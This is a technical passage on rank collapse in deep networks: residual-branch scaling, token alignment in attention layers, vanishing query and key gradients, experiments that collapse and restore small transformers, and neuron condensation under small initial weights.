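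Everett checked the independence assumption on GPT-2 Small and Medium, language models with 12 and 24 blocks. The assumption held at initialisation, but after training the branch Jacobians of different blocks had an average cosine of 0.18 in Small and 0.15 in Medium, and their sum was about twice as large as independence predicts. The formulas therefore describe random networks well but are only approximate for trained ones.

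### The cost to composition

Making every branch negligible preserves the Jacobian's rank perfectly, but the network then computes almost nothing. Short of that extreme, a low branch-to-skip ratio makes short paths dominate. In a 48-block Pre-Norm network with $\beta=1$, Everett found that paths through only three branches contributed the most to the Jacobian. With $\beta=1/\sqrt{48}$, the path through no branches contributed the most. The gradient that reaches a layer along a short path carries little information about how later layers will process its output, so it does little to train the layer to work with them. The network then resembles an ensemble of shallow networks whose outputs are added together.

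Trained networks show signs of this. Veit and colleagues reported in 2016 that deleting or reordering single layers of a residual network barely changed its output. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that individual deep layers of Pre-Norm language models can be removed with little loss. The shrinking ratio that preserves rank would explain why these layers matter little. Many leading language models nevertheless keep $\beta=1$, and Everett suggests that stronger branches may help layers build on one another.

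That suggestion is based on the sizes of gradient terms, and Everett did not measure composition in trained networks. A small gradient term can still have a large effect over many steps, and neighbouring layers might learn to compose in pairs and later with other layers. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that transformers with unusually small initial weights, and hence weak branches, were the ones that learned to compose functions instead of memorising them.

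### A second matrix prevents a shared mean

Skip connections protect the Jacobian, but they can damage the feature matrix, because whatever the branches add to the stream stays there. For example, the outputs of a branch $f(h)=\operatorname{ReLU}(Wh)$ are nonnegative for any $W$, so every block adds a component in the all-ones direction to every input's feature vector. These components add up in proportion to depth, while the parts that differ between blocks add up like a random walk, in proportion to the square root of depth. Eventually the shared mean dominates, and the feature vectors of all inputs converge to the same direction.

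Everett computes how strongly the blocks agree. Once the mean dominates, the cosine between the average outputs of any two branches is

$$c=\frac{\mathbb E[\sigma(z)]^2}{\mathbb E[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

which is $1/\pi\approx0.318$ for ReLU. It is the same constant that gives the cosine between two perpendicular inputs after one ReLU layer. The measured value was 0.320, and it was the same for neighbouring blocks and distant ones.

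A second weight matrix after the activation sends the all-ones vector to a different random direction in each block, so the average outputs of different blocks are uncorrelated. Their sum then grows only as the square root of depth. Everett compared the two designs in Pre-Norm networks with 512 blocks and 256 units.

| Branch | Share of squared size in the top direction | Effective rank of $H$ |
|---|---|---|
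| ReLU, one matrix | 1.00 | about 2 |
| ReLU, two matrices | 0.70 | about half the width |

The stable rank is the reciprocal of the share in the middle column, so it is only about 1.4 for the two-matrix network. The second matrix hardly helps by that measure, but it keeps the effective rank from collapsing because the remaining 30% spreads over many directions.

Normalising the branch's input cannot remove the shared mean, because the activation creates it afterwards. Even LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean across a vector's entries before rescaling, only slowed the collapse when applied to the input. Subtracting the mean after the activation kept the effective rank at about 75% of the width with a single matrix. Rescaling without subtracting the mean had no effect. Tanh does not create a shared mean, so it needs neither remedy.

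### Expanding the width

The branch in a transformer usually expands the stream from $d$ to $m=4d$ hidden units before contracting it again. The expansion affects the branch Jacobian,

$$J_f=W_{\text{down}}\,D\,W_{\text{up}},$$

where $D$ holds the activation's slopes. For ReLU, $D$ deletes the rows of $W_{\text{up}}$ that belong to inactive units and leaves about $pm$ of them. These rows can span all $d$ directions only if $pm\ge d$, so the branch Jacobian becomes full rank at an expansion of

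$$\frac md=\frac1p ,$$

which is 2 for ReLU. For the smooth activations GELU and SiLU, whose slopes are almost never exactly zero, Everett obtains approximate thresholds of 2.2 and 2.6 from the same formula.

The threshold describes an average in a very wide network. With $d=256$ and $m=512$, the number of active units varies around 256 with a standard deviation of 11, so the Jacobian falls short of full rank at almost half of all random draws. Near dependence also persists at the threshold. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the spectrum of large random matrices, puts the squared singular values of the remaining rows, suitably scaled, between

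$$\Big(1-\frac1{\sqrt\gamma}\Big)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt\gamma}\Big)^2,\qquad\gamma=\frac{pm}d .$$

At $\gamma=1$ the lower limit is zero. At the usual fourfold expansion, $\gamma=2$ for ReLU, and the largest singular value is 5.8 times the smallest. An eightfold expansion reduces this ratio to 3.0.

Contracting back to $d$ dimensions undoes part of the gain from widening the branch. On the $d$-dimensional space that reaches it, $W_{\text{down}}$ acts like a square Gaussian matrix, which has some tiny singular values. Widening raises the effective rank of $J_f$ but leaves its smallest singular values close to zero. The full stack needs skip connections to preserve the corresponding directions.

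### Does initial Jacobian rank predict trainability?

Everett tested the link to training on CIFAR-10, using networks with 256 units, two square matrices per branch and $\beta=1$. The experiments covered a grid of initialisation scales $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 4 and depths from 12 to 384 blocks. For each combination, Everett measured the effective rank of the Jacobian at initialisation, trained one network at each of several learning rates, and kept the best test accuracy.

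Pre-Norm networks kept an effective rank above 20% of the width and trained at every point on the grid. Post-Norm networks failed when their effective rank collapsed to 1–2% of the width, and their accuracy dropped towards the 10% expected from guessing. The range of usable learning rates narrowed before accuracy dropped. At $\alpha=1$, the largest learning rate that worked fell about thirtyfold between depths 12 and 96, while the best accuracy held up until depth 192, where it dropped to 18%.

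Jacobian rank separates trainable from untrainable networks on this grid, but the test does not show whether trainable networks benefit from depth, because shallow networks already do as well as deep ones on this task. Depth, $\alpha$ and the type of normalisation also varied along with the rank, and each could affect training in other ways. At $\alpha=0.5$, the deepest Post-Norm network trained only at the smallest learning rate tested, $3\times10^{-5}$, so some of the networks that failed might have trained at a smaller one.

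On the same task, the rank of the features was a poor predictor of whether a network would train. Without normalisation, single-matrix networks failed to train at about 50 blocks and two-matrix networks at about 100, but the size of the stream grew twice as fast in the single-matrix networks. When Everett added Pre-Norm to control the size, the two designs performed within a percentage point of each other at every depth up to 1,000 blocks, even though the single-matrix features started with an effective rank of about 2. As in Nachum and colleagues' experiment, networks with nearly dependent features trained normally once their signals had a reasonable size.

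## Attention layers and tokens that become alike

Attention layers in transformers can also cause near dependence. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a feature vector for each one, so for a single text $H$ has one row per token. Attention replaces each row with a weighted average of the rows, so stacking many attention layers can make all the tokens nearly identical. Once they are, the gradient that would train the network to choose which tokens to attend to disappears.

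### Attention as a weighted average

An attention layer first computes a score for each pair of tokens:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{h_iW_QW_K^\top h_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Here $h_i$ is row $i$ of $H$, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are trained matrices with $d_k$ columns, called the query and key weights. Softmax turns the scores for token $i$ into positive attention weights $P_{ij}=e^{a_{ij}}/\sum_k e^{a_{ik}}$, which sum to 1 over $j$. The layer's output is $PHW_V$, where $W_V$ holds the value weights. Each token's new vector is thus a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, multiplied by the same matrix $W_V$.

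Suppose a text has two tokens, with attention weights 0.7 and 0.3 for the first and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second. A feature with values 0 and 1 at the two tokens then becomes 0.3 and 0.6, so the difference falls from 1 to 0.3. Ten such layers reduce it to about 0.000006. In general, if every attention weight is at least $\varepsilon$, averaging over $n$ tokens multiplies the gap between a feature's largest and smallest values by at most $1-n\varepsilon$.

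### The rate of collapse in pure attention

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that the collapse can be much faster than this, because the averaging becomes more uniform as the tokens become more alike. Write $H=\mathbf 1x^\top+R$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, $x$ is a vector that all tokens share and $R$ holds their deviations from it. In the scores, the only term that can make two tokens use different attention weights is $RW_QW_K^\top R^\top$, which is quadratic in $R$. If it were zero, every token would compute the same average, and all the tokens would be identical after one layer. The new deviations come from these small differences in attention weights multiplied by the old deviations, so they are cubic in $R$. After $L$ layers,

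$$\|R_L\|\le\kappa^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\|R_0\|^{3^L}.$$

The size $\|R\|$ is the geometric mean of the largest absolute row sum and the largest absolute column sum. The constant $\kappa$ grows with the size of the weights and the number of attention heads (separate sets of attention weights whose outputs the layer adds together). With $\kappa=1$ and initial deviations of size 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and $7\times10^{-9}$ after three. Dong and colleagues call this rate doubly exponential.

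The bound shrinks only if $\kappa\|R_0\|^2$ is below 1, so it doesn't guarantee collapse when the weights are large or the tokens are very different. In experiments, Dong and colleagues saw collapse far outside this range.

The theorem also assumes that every token can attend to every other. Language models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Even identical tokens then compute different averages, because each averages over a different part of the text. If attention is uniform and a feature has the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on along the text, the next layer computes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on. Each layer exactly halves the differences, apart from the effect of the value weights. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proves that collapse under causal and many sparse masks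 is at least exponential, provided that the query and key weights and the products of the value matrices stay bounded. It also shows that normalisation can prevent complete collapse for suitable value weights, contrary to a claim by Dong and colleagues that it plays no role.

Under a causal mask, collapse produces only near linear dependence. The attention matrix $P$ is triangular with positive diagonal entries, so it is invertible, and a square Gaussian value matrix is almost surely invertible. A stack of such single-head layers therefore preserves the exact rank of $H$ at every depth, even as the rows converge to a common vector.

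Text length matters as well as depth. *Mind the Gap* (2024) finds that longer text makes tokens more alike within a single random attention layer, because the largest eigenvalue of $P$ separates further from the rest.

### What skip connections and feedforward layers change

Skip connections let each token keep its own vector. Dong and colleagues prove that, in networks with skip connections, infinitely many choices of weights keep the deviations from shrinking at any depth. Their example sets all value weights to zero, so attention contributes nothing. The result shows that some weights prevent collapse, but not that ordinary weights do.

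Feedforward layers act on each token separately. In the theorem, they multiply $\kappa$ by a bound on how much they can stretch differences between tokens, so they can slow the collapse. They don't always slow it, since random ReLU layers pull feature vectors together.

Dong and colleagues tested three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the skip connections, the tokens collapsed rapidly in all three, both before and after training. The feedforward layers made no visible difference, but their inputs were unlike any they had received in training. *Controllable AI* (2026) reproduces an experiment that varies the strength of the skip connections continuously. In ALBERT and in Mamba, a recurrent architecture without attention, the tokens collapse when the strength is near zero and recover as it grows.

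Skip connections of ordinary strength only delay the alignment in sufficiently deep random networks, according to Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*. They assume uniform attention, which is a good approximation for small random query and key weights, and they leave out normalisation and the feedforward activation. Each attention layer then adds the same random vector to every token. On average this doubles the squared length of the tokens' shared component, while the differences between tokens stay the same. If $n$ tokens start out perpendicular and equally long, their formulas give an average cosine after $L$ blocks of

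$$\rho_L=\frac{2^L-1}{2^L+n-1}.$$

For 100 tokens, the cosine is 0.24 after five blocks and 0.91 after ten. Multiplying each branch by $1/\sqrt L$ limits it to about 0.017 at any depth. The same scaling keeps the Jacobian's rank independent of depth. Noci and colleagues also found that Pre-Norm slows the alignment when the branches are not scaled down.

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that skip connections generically prevent rank collapse. The argument rests on a theorem about exact rank, which states that adding the attention output to $H$ raises the rank for almost every rank-deficient $H$. But "almost every" refers to volume in the space of all matrices, where rank-deficient matrices have zero volume, so the theorem is vacuous as stated.

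A simple case shows what is true. If the tokens are multiples $a_i$ of one vector $x$, a single-head layer with a skip connection produces

$$ax^\top+(Pa)(W_V^\top x)^\top ,$$

which usually has rank 2. If the tokens are identical, however, $a$ is a column of ones and so is $Pa$, and the rank stays at 1. Skip connections cannot separate identical tokens, and a higher exact rank does not prevent the near dependence that Noci and colleagues describe.

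### Why the query and key gradients vanish

The query and key weights affect the output only by changing how much each token contributes to the average. If all the tokens have the same vector, every weighted average of them is that vector, so changing these weights has no effect. Noci and colleagues work out what happens when the tokens are merely similar. Let attention be uniform, so that $P_{ij}=1/n$, and change the query weights by a small amount $dW_Q$. The attention weights change by

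$$dP_{ij}=\frac{1}{n\sqrt{d_k}}\,h_i\,dW_Q\,W_K^\top(h_j-\bar h)^\top ,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average token. Multiplying by $h_jW_V$ and summing over $j$ gives the change in token $i$'s output:

$$ds_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,h_i\,dW_Q\,W_K^\top C\,W_V,\qquad C=\frac1n\sum_j(h_j-\bar h)^\top(h_j-\bar h).$$

$C$ is the covariance matrix of the tokens. When the tokens are identical, $C$ and the gradient for the query weights are both zero. By the same calculation, the gradient for the key weights is also zero.

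When every pair of tokens has correlation $\rho$, the squared size of this derivative is proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$, so raising the correlation from 0 to 0.99 makes the derivative 100 times smaller. For the value weights, the squared size is proportional to $1+\rho(n-1)$, so with $n=100$ tokens the same increase in correlation makes the derivative about 10 times larger. A network with similar tokens can still learn what to do with the average, but it learns very slowly which tokens to average.

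Tokens that are different multiples of one vector give $H$ rank one, but their covariance $C$ is not zero. Noci and colleagues' remark that $C$ is zero whenever $H$ has rank one is therefore not quite right. Their theorem about vanishing gradients is unaffected, because it assumes identical tokens. In practice, normalising the vectors before attention often removes the distinction, because it makes tokens that differ only in length identical.

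Query and key gradients can be small even when tokens are diverse. In *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) studied attention with random weights on very long texts. If the standard deviation of the attention scores is below a threshold, attention is nearly uniform and these gradients vanish. For 1,000 perpendicular tokens the threshold is about 3.7, though finite length can roughly halve it. Above the threshold, each token attends to a few others picked out by the random weights, which they call entropy collapse. Skip connections do not prevent it.

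They conclude that a network should start below the threshold and have strong skip connections. Training can then begin because the skip connections carry gradients to the token vectors, and changing those vectors makes the query and key gradients non-zero. As they predicted, a 60-layer BERT-style model failed to train on short stories when its initialisation produced either kind of collapse. Their theory covers models without a causal mask. With a causal mask, they expect collapse only among tokens late in a long text.

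### Collapsing a transformer during training

These results concern random networks or networks whose skip connections someone removed after training. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, instead caused a collapse during training and then tried to reverse it. They trained small causal language models of 12 and 24 blocks, with 128 features per token and about 9 and 11 million parameters, on educational web text. Each attention layer and each feedforward layer updated the tokens by

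$$x\leftarrow\alpha x+f(\operatorname{Norm}(x)).$$

Hofmann and Mäder kept the skip scale $\alpha$ at 1 for the first 1,500 steps, then lowered it steadily to 0.02 by step 3,000. They normalised the queries and keys to prevent entropy collapse.

They measured the stable rank of the last block's features after subtracting the average token. It was nearly 8 in a healthy network. They counted a network as collapsed when its stable rank fell below 1.5, and as recovered when it returned to half the healthy value. Stable rank does not depend on scale, so a value near 1 means that the tokens differ along a single direction, but not that the differences are small. Other measurements indicate that the collapsed networks had stopped distinguishing tokens. Their attention was almost uniform. Their loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, was 7.55 to 7.63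 nats, close to the 7.64 of a model that uses only the overall frequency of each token. Healthy networks had losses 1.73 to 1.94 nats lower.

Ten networks collapsed in the main study. Two recovered by themselves almost immediately, which left eight to treat. Hofmann and Mäder continued copies of each for 4,000 steps with different additions to the loss, keeping $\alpha$ at 0.02. With $Q=\sqrt{\operatorname{srank}-1}$ computed from the centred features, they tested three terms:

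- a penalty $1-Q^2/(d-1)$, whose gradient fades as the stable rank approaches 1;
- a hinge $\max(0,s_0-Q)$, where $s_0$ is the healthy value of $Q$, whose gradient does not fade;
- the average squared cosine between tokens.

None of the terms repaired any of the eight networks, even when the penalty or the hinge was four times stronger. Untreated copies did not recover either. Ten further networks with new random seeds gave the same result.

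Weakness alone does not explain why the terms failed. The hinge's gradient was about 9% as large as the gradient of the ordinary loss, and about 31% as large when the hinge was four times as strong. The penalty's gradient was 0.3% as large. Optimisers often cap the total size of the gradient, so Hofmann and Mäder also exempted the added gradient from this cap and used up to ten times the original strength. None of these 32 runs recovered.

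They then measured the gradient in each block. In 17 of 18 collapsed networks, the ordinary loss gave the query and key weights a gradient below $10^{-6}$ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy ones. Noci and colleagues derived this effect for random networks. The hinge had a large gradient in the first block but almost none in the last, because it too can change attention only where the tokens still differ. With the hinge, the stable rank rose to 8 or 9 in the first block but was only 1.6 to 2.7 by the middle block.

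### Restoring the skip connection

Raising $\alpha$ back to 1 as gradually as it had fallen restored the stable rank in all 8 networks, and in all 10 in the replication. Setting it to 1 at once, without changing any weight, made the query and key gradient at least about ten million times larger in every block. Immediately after this change, the stable rank was above the recovery threshold in only 4 of 18 networks, so the other 14 still needed training to recover.

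The networks recovered only at a much higher $\alpha$ than the one at which they had collapsed. Collapse began at 0.02 to 0.03 as $\alpha$ was lowered, but when it was raised again, the 12-block networks recovered at 0.25 or above and the 24-block networks only at 1. Sudden changes in $\alpha$ confirmed that elapsed time alone did not explain the difference. With $\alpha=0.1$, only 2 of 8 networks recovered, although all had been healthy at that value while $\alpha$ was being lowered. With 0.3, 7 of 8 recovered, and with 0.6 all 8 did.

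Networks that had been collapsed for longer were harder to recover. The next table shows how many recovered after a sudden change to $\alpha=0.3$, with the main study first and the replication second.

| Extra steps spent collapsed | 12 blocks | 24 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 3, 5 of 5 | 4 of 5, 4 of 5 |
| 500 | 2 of 3, 3 of 5 | 0 of 5, 0 of 5 |
| 1,500 | 3 of 3, 2 of 5 | 0 of 5, 0 of 5 |
| 3,000 | 1 of 3, 0 of 5 | 0 of 5, 0 of 5 |

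Hofmann and Mäder did not find out what changes during this time and did not test whether a delayed return to $\alpha=1$ would work.

The networks that regained their rank after Hofmann and Mäder restored the skip connection still ended with a loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats above that of healthy networks at the same step. The median gap was 0.44 nats, which means that these networks gave the correct next token about two-thirds of the probability that a healthy network did. Part of the gap may be due to training time lost during the collapse.

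Hofmann and Mäder conclude that repair depends on whether gradients reach the query and key weights, not on the strength of the added term. Their measurements support this, but the comparison favoured the restored skip connection, because the loss terms were tested while the cause of the collapse was still present. A fairer test would add the loss terms at $\alpha=0.1$, where both healthy and collapsed networks can persist.

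### High learning rates with the skip connection intact

A second experiment left $\alpha$ at 1 and raised the learning rate for 200 steps in eight healthy 24-block networks. The stable rank fell below 1.5 within ten steps. After a 16-fold increase, all eight networks recovered their rank without treatment, in 1,110 to 3,540 steps. After a 32-fold increase, none recovered within 4,000 steps, though their stable rank was still rising and had reached 2.7 to 3.4.

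In both cases the query and key gradients were smaller than in healthy networks but far larger than in the networks with weakened skip connections. This fits the explanation that recovery needs a gradient to these weights. But among the networks with the sixteenfold increase, the gap in loss predicted how soon they recovered, and the size of that gradient did not. These networks also ended 0.86 to 1.04 nats worse than copies trained without the burst, so recovered rank was again a poor sign of recovered performance.

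Hofmann and Mäder produced their main collapse by deliberately weakening the skip connection in very small models. Without weakening it, they could not produce a lasting collapse, even with larger weight decay or larger initial weights. Collapse does occur with intact skip connections in larger models. Sun and Waleffe (2026), in *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration*, trained models of about 370 million parameters with seven attention layers in a row. Training became unstable and eventually diverged. At the higher of two learning rates, the early layers had a stable rank close to 1 before the divergence, despite having 1,024 features. Models with Mamba-2 layers in place of attention trained smoothly.

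*KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a 12-layer Post-Norm transformer trained with a learning rate of 0.01. The tokens aligned early in training while the variance of their features grew, and the model diverged. Multiplying each branch by a small enough constant, such as 1/24, reversed both changes before the model diverged. Neither study measured the query and key gradients during the collapse, so it is unknown whether they vanish as they did in Hofmann and Mäder's networks. Trained transformers do not normally reach complete alignment. In GPT-2 Medium, many tokens align almost perfectly but others do not (*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, 2025).

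## How neurons in a layer align during training

Attention makes the rows of $H$ alike. Training can do the same to the columns, even when the layer's initial weights are random and diverse. The units' weight vectors turn towards a few shared directions until many units compute nearly the same feature. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, call this condensation. Small initial weights lead to it. Large ones usually prevent it, but weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, can cause it even then.

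### How aligned ReLU units merge

Treat the bias as one more incoming weight, attached to a constant input of 1. If one ReLU unit has incoming weights $w$ and another has $cw$ with $c>0$, then

$$a_1\operatorname{ReLU}(c\,w^\top x)+a_2\operatorname{ReLU}(w^\top x)=(ca_1+a_2)\operatorname{ReLU}(w^\top x),$$

so one unit can replace both on every input. If all the units in a layer fall into $k$ groups of this kind, the rank of $H$ is at most $k$, however wide the layer is.

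Neurons whose weight vectors point in opposite directions form two separate groups for ReLU but one group for tanh. Tanh neurons whose weight vectors have the same direction but different lengths have only approximately proportional outputs, since $\tanh(3z)$ is not $3\tanh(z)$. During training, the directions usually approach each other without becoming equal, so condensation typically makes the features nearly linearly dependent, and their exact rank can stay high.

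### One equation of motion for every unit

Take a network $f(x)=\sum_j a_j\operatorname{ReLU}(w_j^\top x)$ with squared error, and let the steps of gradient descent become infinitely small. Following the gradients given earlier for a network with one hidden layer, every unit then moves according to the same equations:

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=a_j\,g(w_j),\qquad \frac{da_j}{dt}=w_j^\top g(w_j),\qquad g(w)=\frac2n\sum_{i:\,w^\top x_i>0}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)x_i .$$

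While all the weights are tiny, $f$ is close to zero, so $g(w)$ depends only on the data and on which inputs activate the unit.

Suppose that $a_j$ is positive and equal to the length of $w_j$, and let $u$ be the direction of $w_j$. Then

$$\frac{du}{dt}=g-(u^\top g)\,u,\qquad \frac{d\ln\|w_j\|}{dt}=u^\top g .$$

The unit turns towards $g$ at a speed that does not depend on how small its weights are. Its length grows exponentially but starts tiny, so the unit can finish turning before it noticeably affects the output. A unit with a negative outgoing weight turns away from $g$ instead.

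For example, take the inputs $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ with labels 1 and 3. A unit active on both inputs has $g=(2,1)+3\,(1,2)=(5,7)$. If its outgoing weight is positive, it turns towards $(5,7)$. A unit with a positive outgoing weight that is active on only one input turns towards that input, soon becomes active on the other, and then also turns towards $(5,7)$. Almost every unit with a negative outgoing weight turns away until it is inactive on both inputs, and then stops changing. The active columns of $H$ are then all nearly proportional to $(17,19)$, so the effective rank is close to 1, although the exact rank could be 2. No multiple of $(17,19)$ fits the labels, but the active units can turn together to the direction $(-1,5)$, where their outputs are proportional to 1 and 3.

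### How many directions the data allow

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, first described this early alignment. At the start of training, $g$ is constant within each region of weight space where a unit is active on the same inputs. A unit can settle only in the direction of $g$ or $-g$, and only if that direction lies in the unit's region, so each region allows at most one direction. The number of possible directions is therefore finite and does not depend on the network's width.

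Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved that alignment takes a time proportional to $\ln(1/s)$, where $s$ is the scale of the initial weights. During this time, the outgoing weights grow by a factor of at most $s^{-2\varepsilon}$, for any chosen $\varepsilon$ below $1/3$. With $s=10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon=1/4$, they grow at most a thousandfold and remain tiny. The theorem requires $s$ to be below a threshold set by the data, and it does not cover a small fraction of units that start pointing almost exactly the wrong way. Boursier and Flammarion note that studies of particular data sets usually find neurons aligning with only one or two directions, with four in one case.

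Units with smooth activations align with even fewer directions. Near zero, $\tanh(z)\approx z$, so every unit has the same $g$, proportional to $\sum_i y_ix_i$, whichever region it is in. All units turn towards that direction or its opposite. More generally, experiments summarised by Xu and colleagues suggest that units align with at most $2p$ directions, where $p$ is the lowest order at which the activation has a nonzero derivative at the origin. For tanh, $p=1$. For $z\tanh(z)$, $p=2$, and the units aligned with two pairs of opposite directions.

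Chen and Luo (2024), in *On the Dynamics of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, extend the argument to two hidden layers. When the weights are tiny, the incoming weights of every first-layer unit change only along the same direction, $\sum_i y_ix_i$. In their simplified equations, the weights become infinite in finite time, whereas with one hidden layer they grow only exponentially. The parts of the random starting weights perpendicular to this direction do not grow, so the first weight matrix becomes nearly rank one. Proving that each unit aligns requires a further assumption about the last stage of growth, which they support with experiments.

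### From a few groups to more

One or two groups usually cannot fit the data, so more groups have to form. Maennel and colleagues show that a group's size grows exponentially at a rate proportional to the length of its $g$. The group with the longest $g$ therefore grows large first and reduces the error. This changes $g$ for the units that are still small, and some of them begin to grow in new directions. The network ends up with a function that could also result from adding one tiny unit at a time and training after each addition.

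A network with 200 units, trained on five points with alternating labels 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, fitted a complicated curve when its initial weights were large. When they were below about a tenth of that scale, it joined the points with straight lines.

The later groups depend on units that did not join the first alignment. If all labels are positive and the inputs lie inside the unit ball, there is only one direction to align with. In the limit of infinitely small initial weights, the trained network is then equivalent to one with a single unit, which in general cannot fit the data. Ordinary small weights leave less time for alignment, so some units remain in other regions and can grow later. However, Boursier and Flammarion give a simple data set on which early alignment prevents networks with small initial weights from ever reaching zero error, even with infinitely many units and unlimited training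 time.

Xu and colleagues show the rise in a layer of 100 ReLU units. The target is

$$-\operatorname{ReLU}(x)+\operatorname{ReLU}(2(x+0.3))-\operatorname{ReLU}(1.5(x-0.4))+\operatorname{ReLU}(0.5(x-0.8)),$$

a piecewise linear function with four bends, sampled evenly between −1 and 1. The initial weights have a standard deviation of $10^{-4}$. Plots of each unit's direction and size show the active units gathering in a few directions, with more directions appearing as training continues. Some units are inactive on every training input, so they receive no gradient and keep their random directions.

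### The phase diagram

How small the initial weights must be depends on the width. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (2020) considers the network

$$f(x)=\frac1\alpha\sum_{k=1}^d a_k\operatorname{ReLU}(w_k^\top x),$$

where the initial $a_k$ have standard deviation $\beta_1$ and the entries of $w_k$ have standard deviation $\beta_2$. Two exponents describe how these scales change with width:

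$$\gamma=-\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac{\ln(\beta_1\beta_2/\alpha)}{\ln d},\qquad \gamma'=-\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac{\ln(\beta_1/\beta_2)}{\ln d}.$$

A large $\gamma$ means that each unit initially contributes little to the output, and a large $\gamma'$ means that the outgoing weights start much smaller than the incoming ones.

As the width grows, the largest change in the incoming weights during training, relative to their initial size, goes to zero in the linear regime ($\gamma<1$ or $\gamma'>\gamma-1$) and to infinity in the condensed regime ($\gamma>1$ and $\gamma'<\gamma-1$).

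A rough calculation gives the same boundaries. If all the units change their incoming weights by a fraction $\delta$ in a coordinated way, the output changes by about $d\,\delta\,\beta_1\beta_2/\alpha=\delta\,d^{1-\gamma}$. Fitting the labels takes an output change of order 1, so $\delta$ must be about $d^{\gamma-1}$, which is negligible for large $d$ when $\gamma<1$. When $\gamma>1$, the outgoing weights can still fit the data with little change in the incoming weights if they start small enough. They must reach a size of about $\alpha/(d\beta_2)$, which is $d^{\gamma-1-\gamma'}$ times $\beta_2$. Gradient descent with tiny steps keeps $a_k^2-\|w_k\|^2$ constant, so the incoming weights barely change if $d^{\gamma-1-\gamma'}$ goes to zero, that is, when $\gamma'>\gamma-1$.

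The definitions place some familiar initialisations as follows, for a fixed number of inputs and outputs.

| Initialisation | $\gamma$ | $\gamma'$ | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 1/2 | 1/2 | linear |
| Standard deviation 1 in both layers, $\alpha=\sqrt d$ | 1/2 | 0 | linear |
| Glorot and Bengio | 1 | 0 | boundary |
| Standard deviation 1 in both layers, $\alpha=d$ | 1 | 0 | boundary |
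| Standard deviation $1/d^2$ in both layers | 4 | 0 | condensed |

The last row gives the scale of the 100-unit example. A fixed standard deviation does not keep a network in the same regime as it widens. With 0.01 in both layers and $\alpha=1$, the product $\beta_1\beta_2$ is $10^{-4}$, which corresponds to $\gamma=2$ at 100 units but $\gamma=1$ at 10,000. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the exponent fixed when scaling up a network.

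In the linear regime, the trained features stay close to the initial ones, so the units remain diverse. In the condensed regime, the theorem shows only that the weights move far from their initial values. Experiments show that they also align, and the analysis of tiny weights supports this finding. *Empirical Phase Diagram for Three-layer Neural Networks with Infinite Width* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) extends the diagram to two hidden ReLU layers by experiment, and *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) covers a wide class of smooth activations.

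When initial weights are small, they take a long time to grow away from zero. Dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, causes condensation without this delay. In experiments that Xu and colleagues describe, tanh networks with 1,000 units per hidden layer and ordinary initial weights condensed when trained with dropout. A short calculation suggests why. With squared error, dropout in the last hidden layer adds an average penalty proportional to $\sum_j a_j^2h_{ij}^2$ for each input $i$, where $h_{ij}$ is the output of unit $j$. If $k$ identical units share a contribution equally, each supplies $1/k$ of it, so the penalty is $k$ times smaller than if one unit supplied it all.

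### Convolutional networks

Xu and colleagues also looked for condensation in image networks by training a network with one convolutional layer of 32 small filters on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used tanh and extremely small initial weights. At the start, the cosines between filters showed no groups. When the network reached 100% training accuracy, the filters had gathered around two opposite directions. This pattern was clearer in the filters' outputs on all 70,000 images than in their weights. Opposite directions count as one group for tanh, so the 32 filters did little more than one could, but test accuracy was still 97.62%.

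Alignment was less extreme in ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. In a version trained on ImageNet, both the weights and the outputs of the last convolutional layer formed clear groups, while those of the first layer formed much weaker ones. These measurements come from one network after training, so they cannot show how the groups arose or whether the initial weights played any part. Cosines also detect only pairs of similar units, so they miss linear relations among three or more.

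### The staircase in effective rank

Yang, Zhao and Zhu (2025), in *Effective Rank and the Staircase Phenomenon*, report that features become more independent during training, which looks like the opposite of alignment. They treat each unit in the last hidden layer as a function $\phi_j(x)$, form the matrix with entries $\int\phi_i(x)\phi_j(x)\,dx$, and count its eigenvalues above $10^{-6}$. They call this count the effective rank, but it differs from the entropy-based measure of the same name.

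In the main experiment, tanh networks with two or four hidden layers of 25 or 50 units were trained on the function $\cos x+\cos2x+\cos30x$. The count rose in steps, and the loss fell sharply when the count rose. In three of the four networks, the count eventually reached the full width. The fourth, with two layers of 25 units, did not fit the function well. The pattern also appeared with ReLU, on handwritten digits and in solving differential equations. *Structured First-Layer Initialization Pre-Training Techniques to Accelerate Training Process Based on ε-Rank* (2025) also links long plateaus in the loss to a stagnant count.

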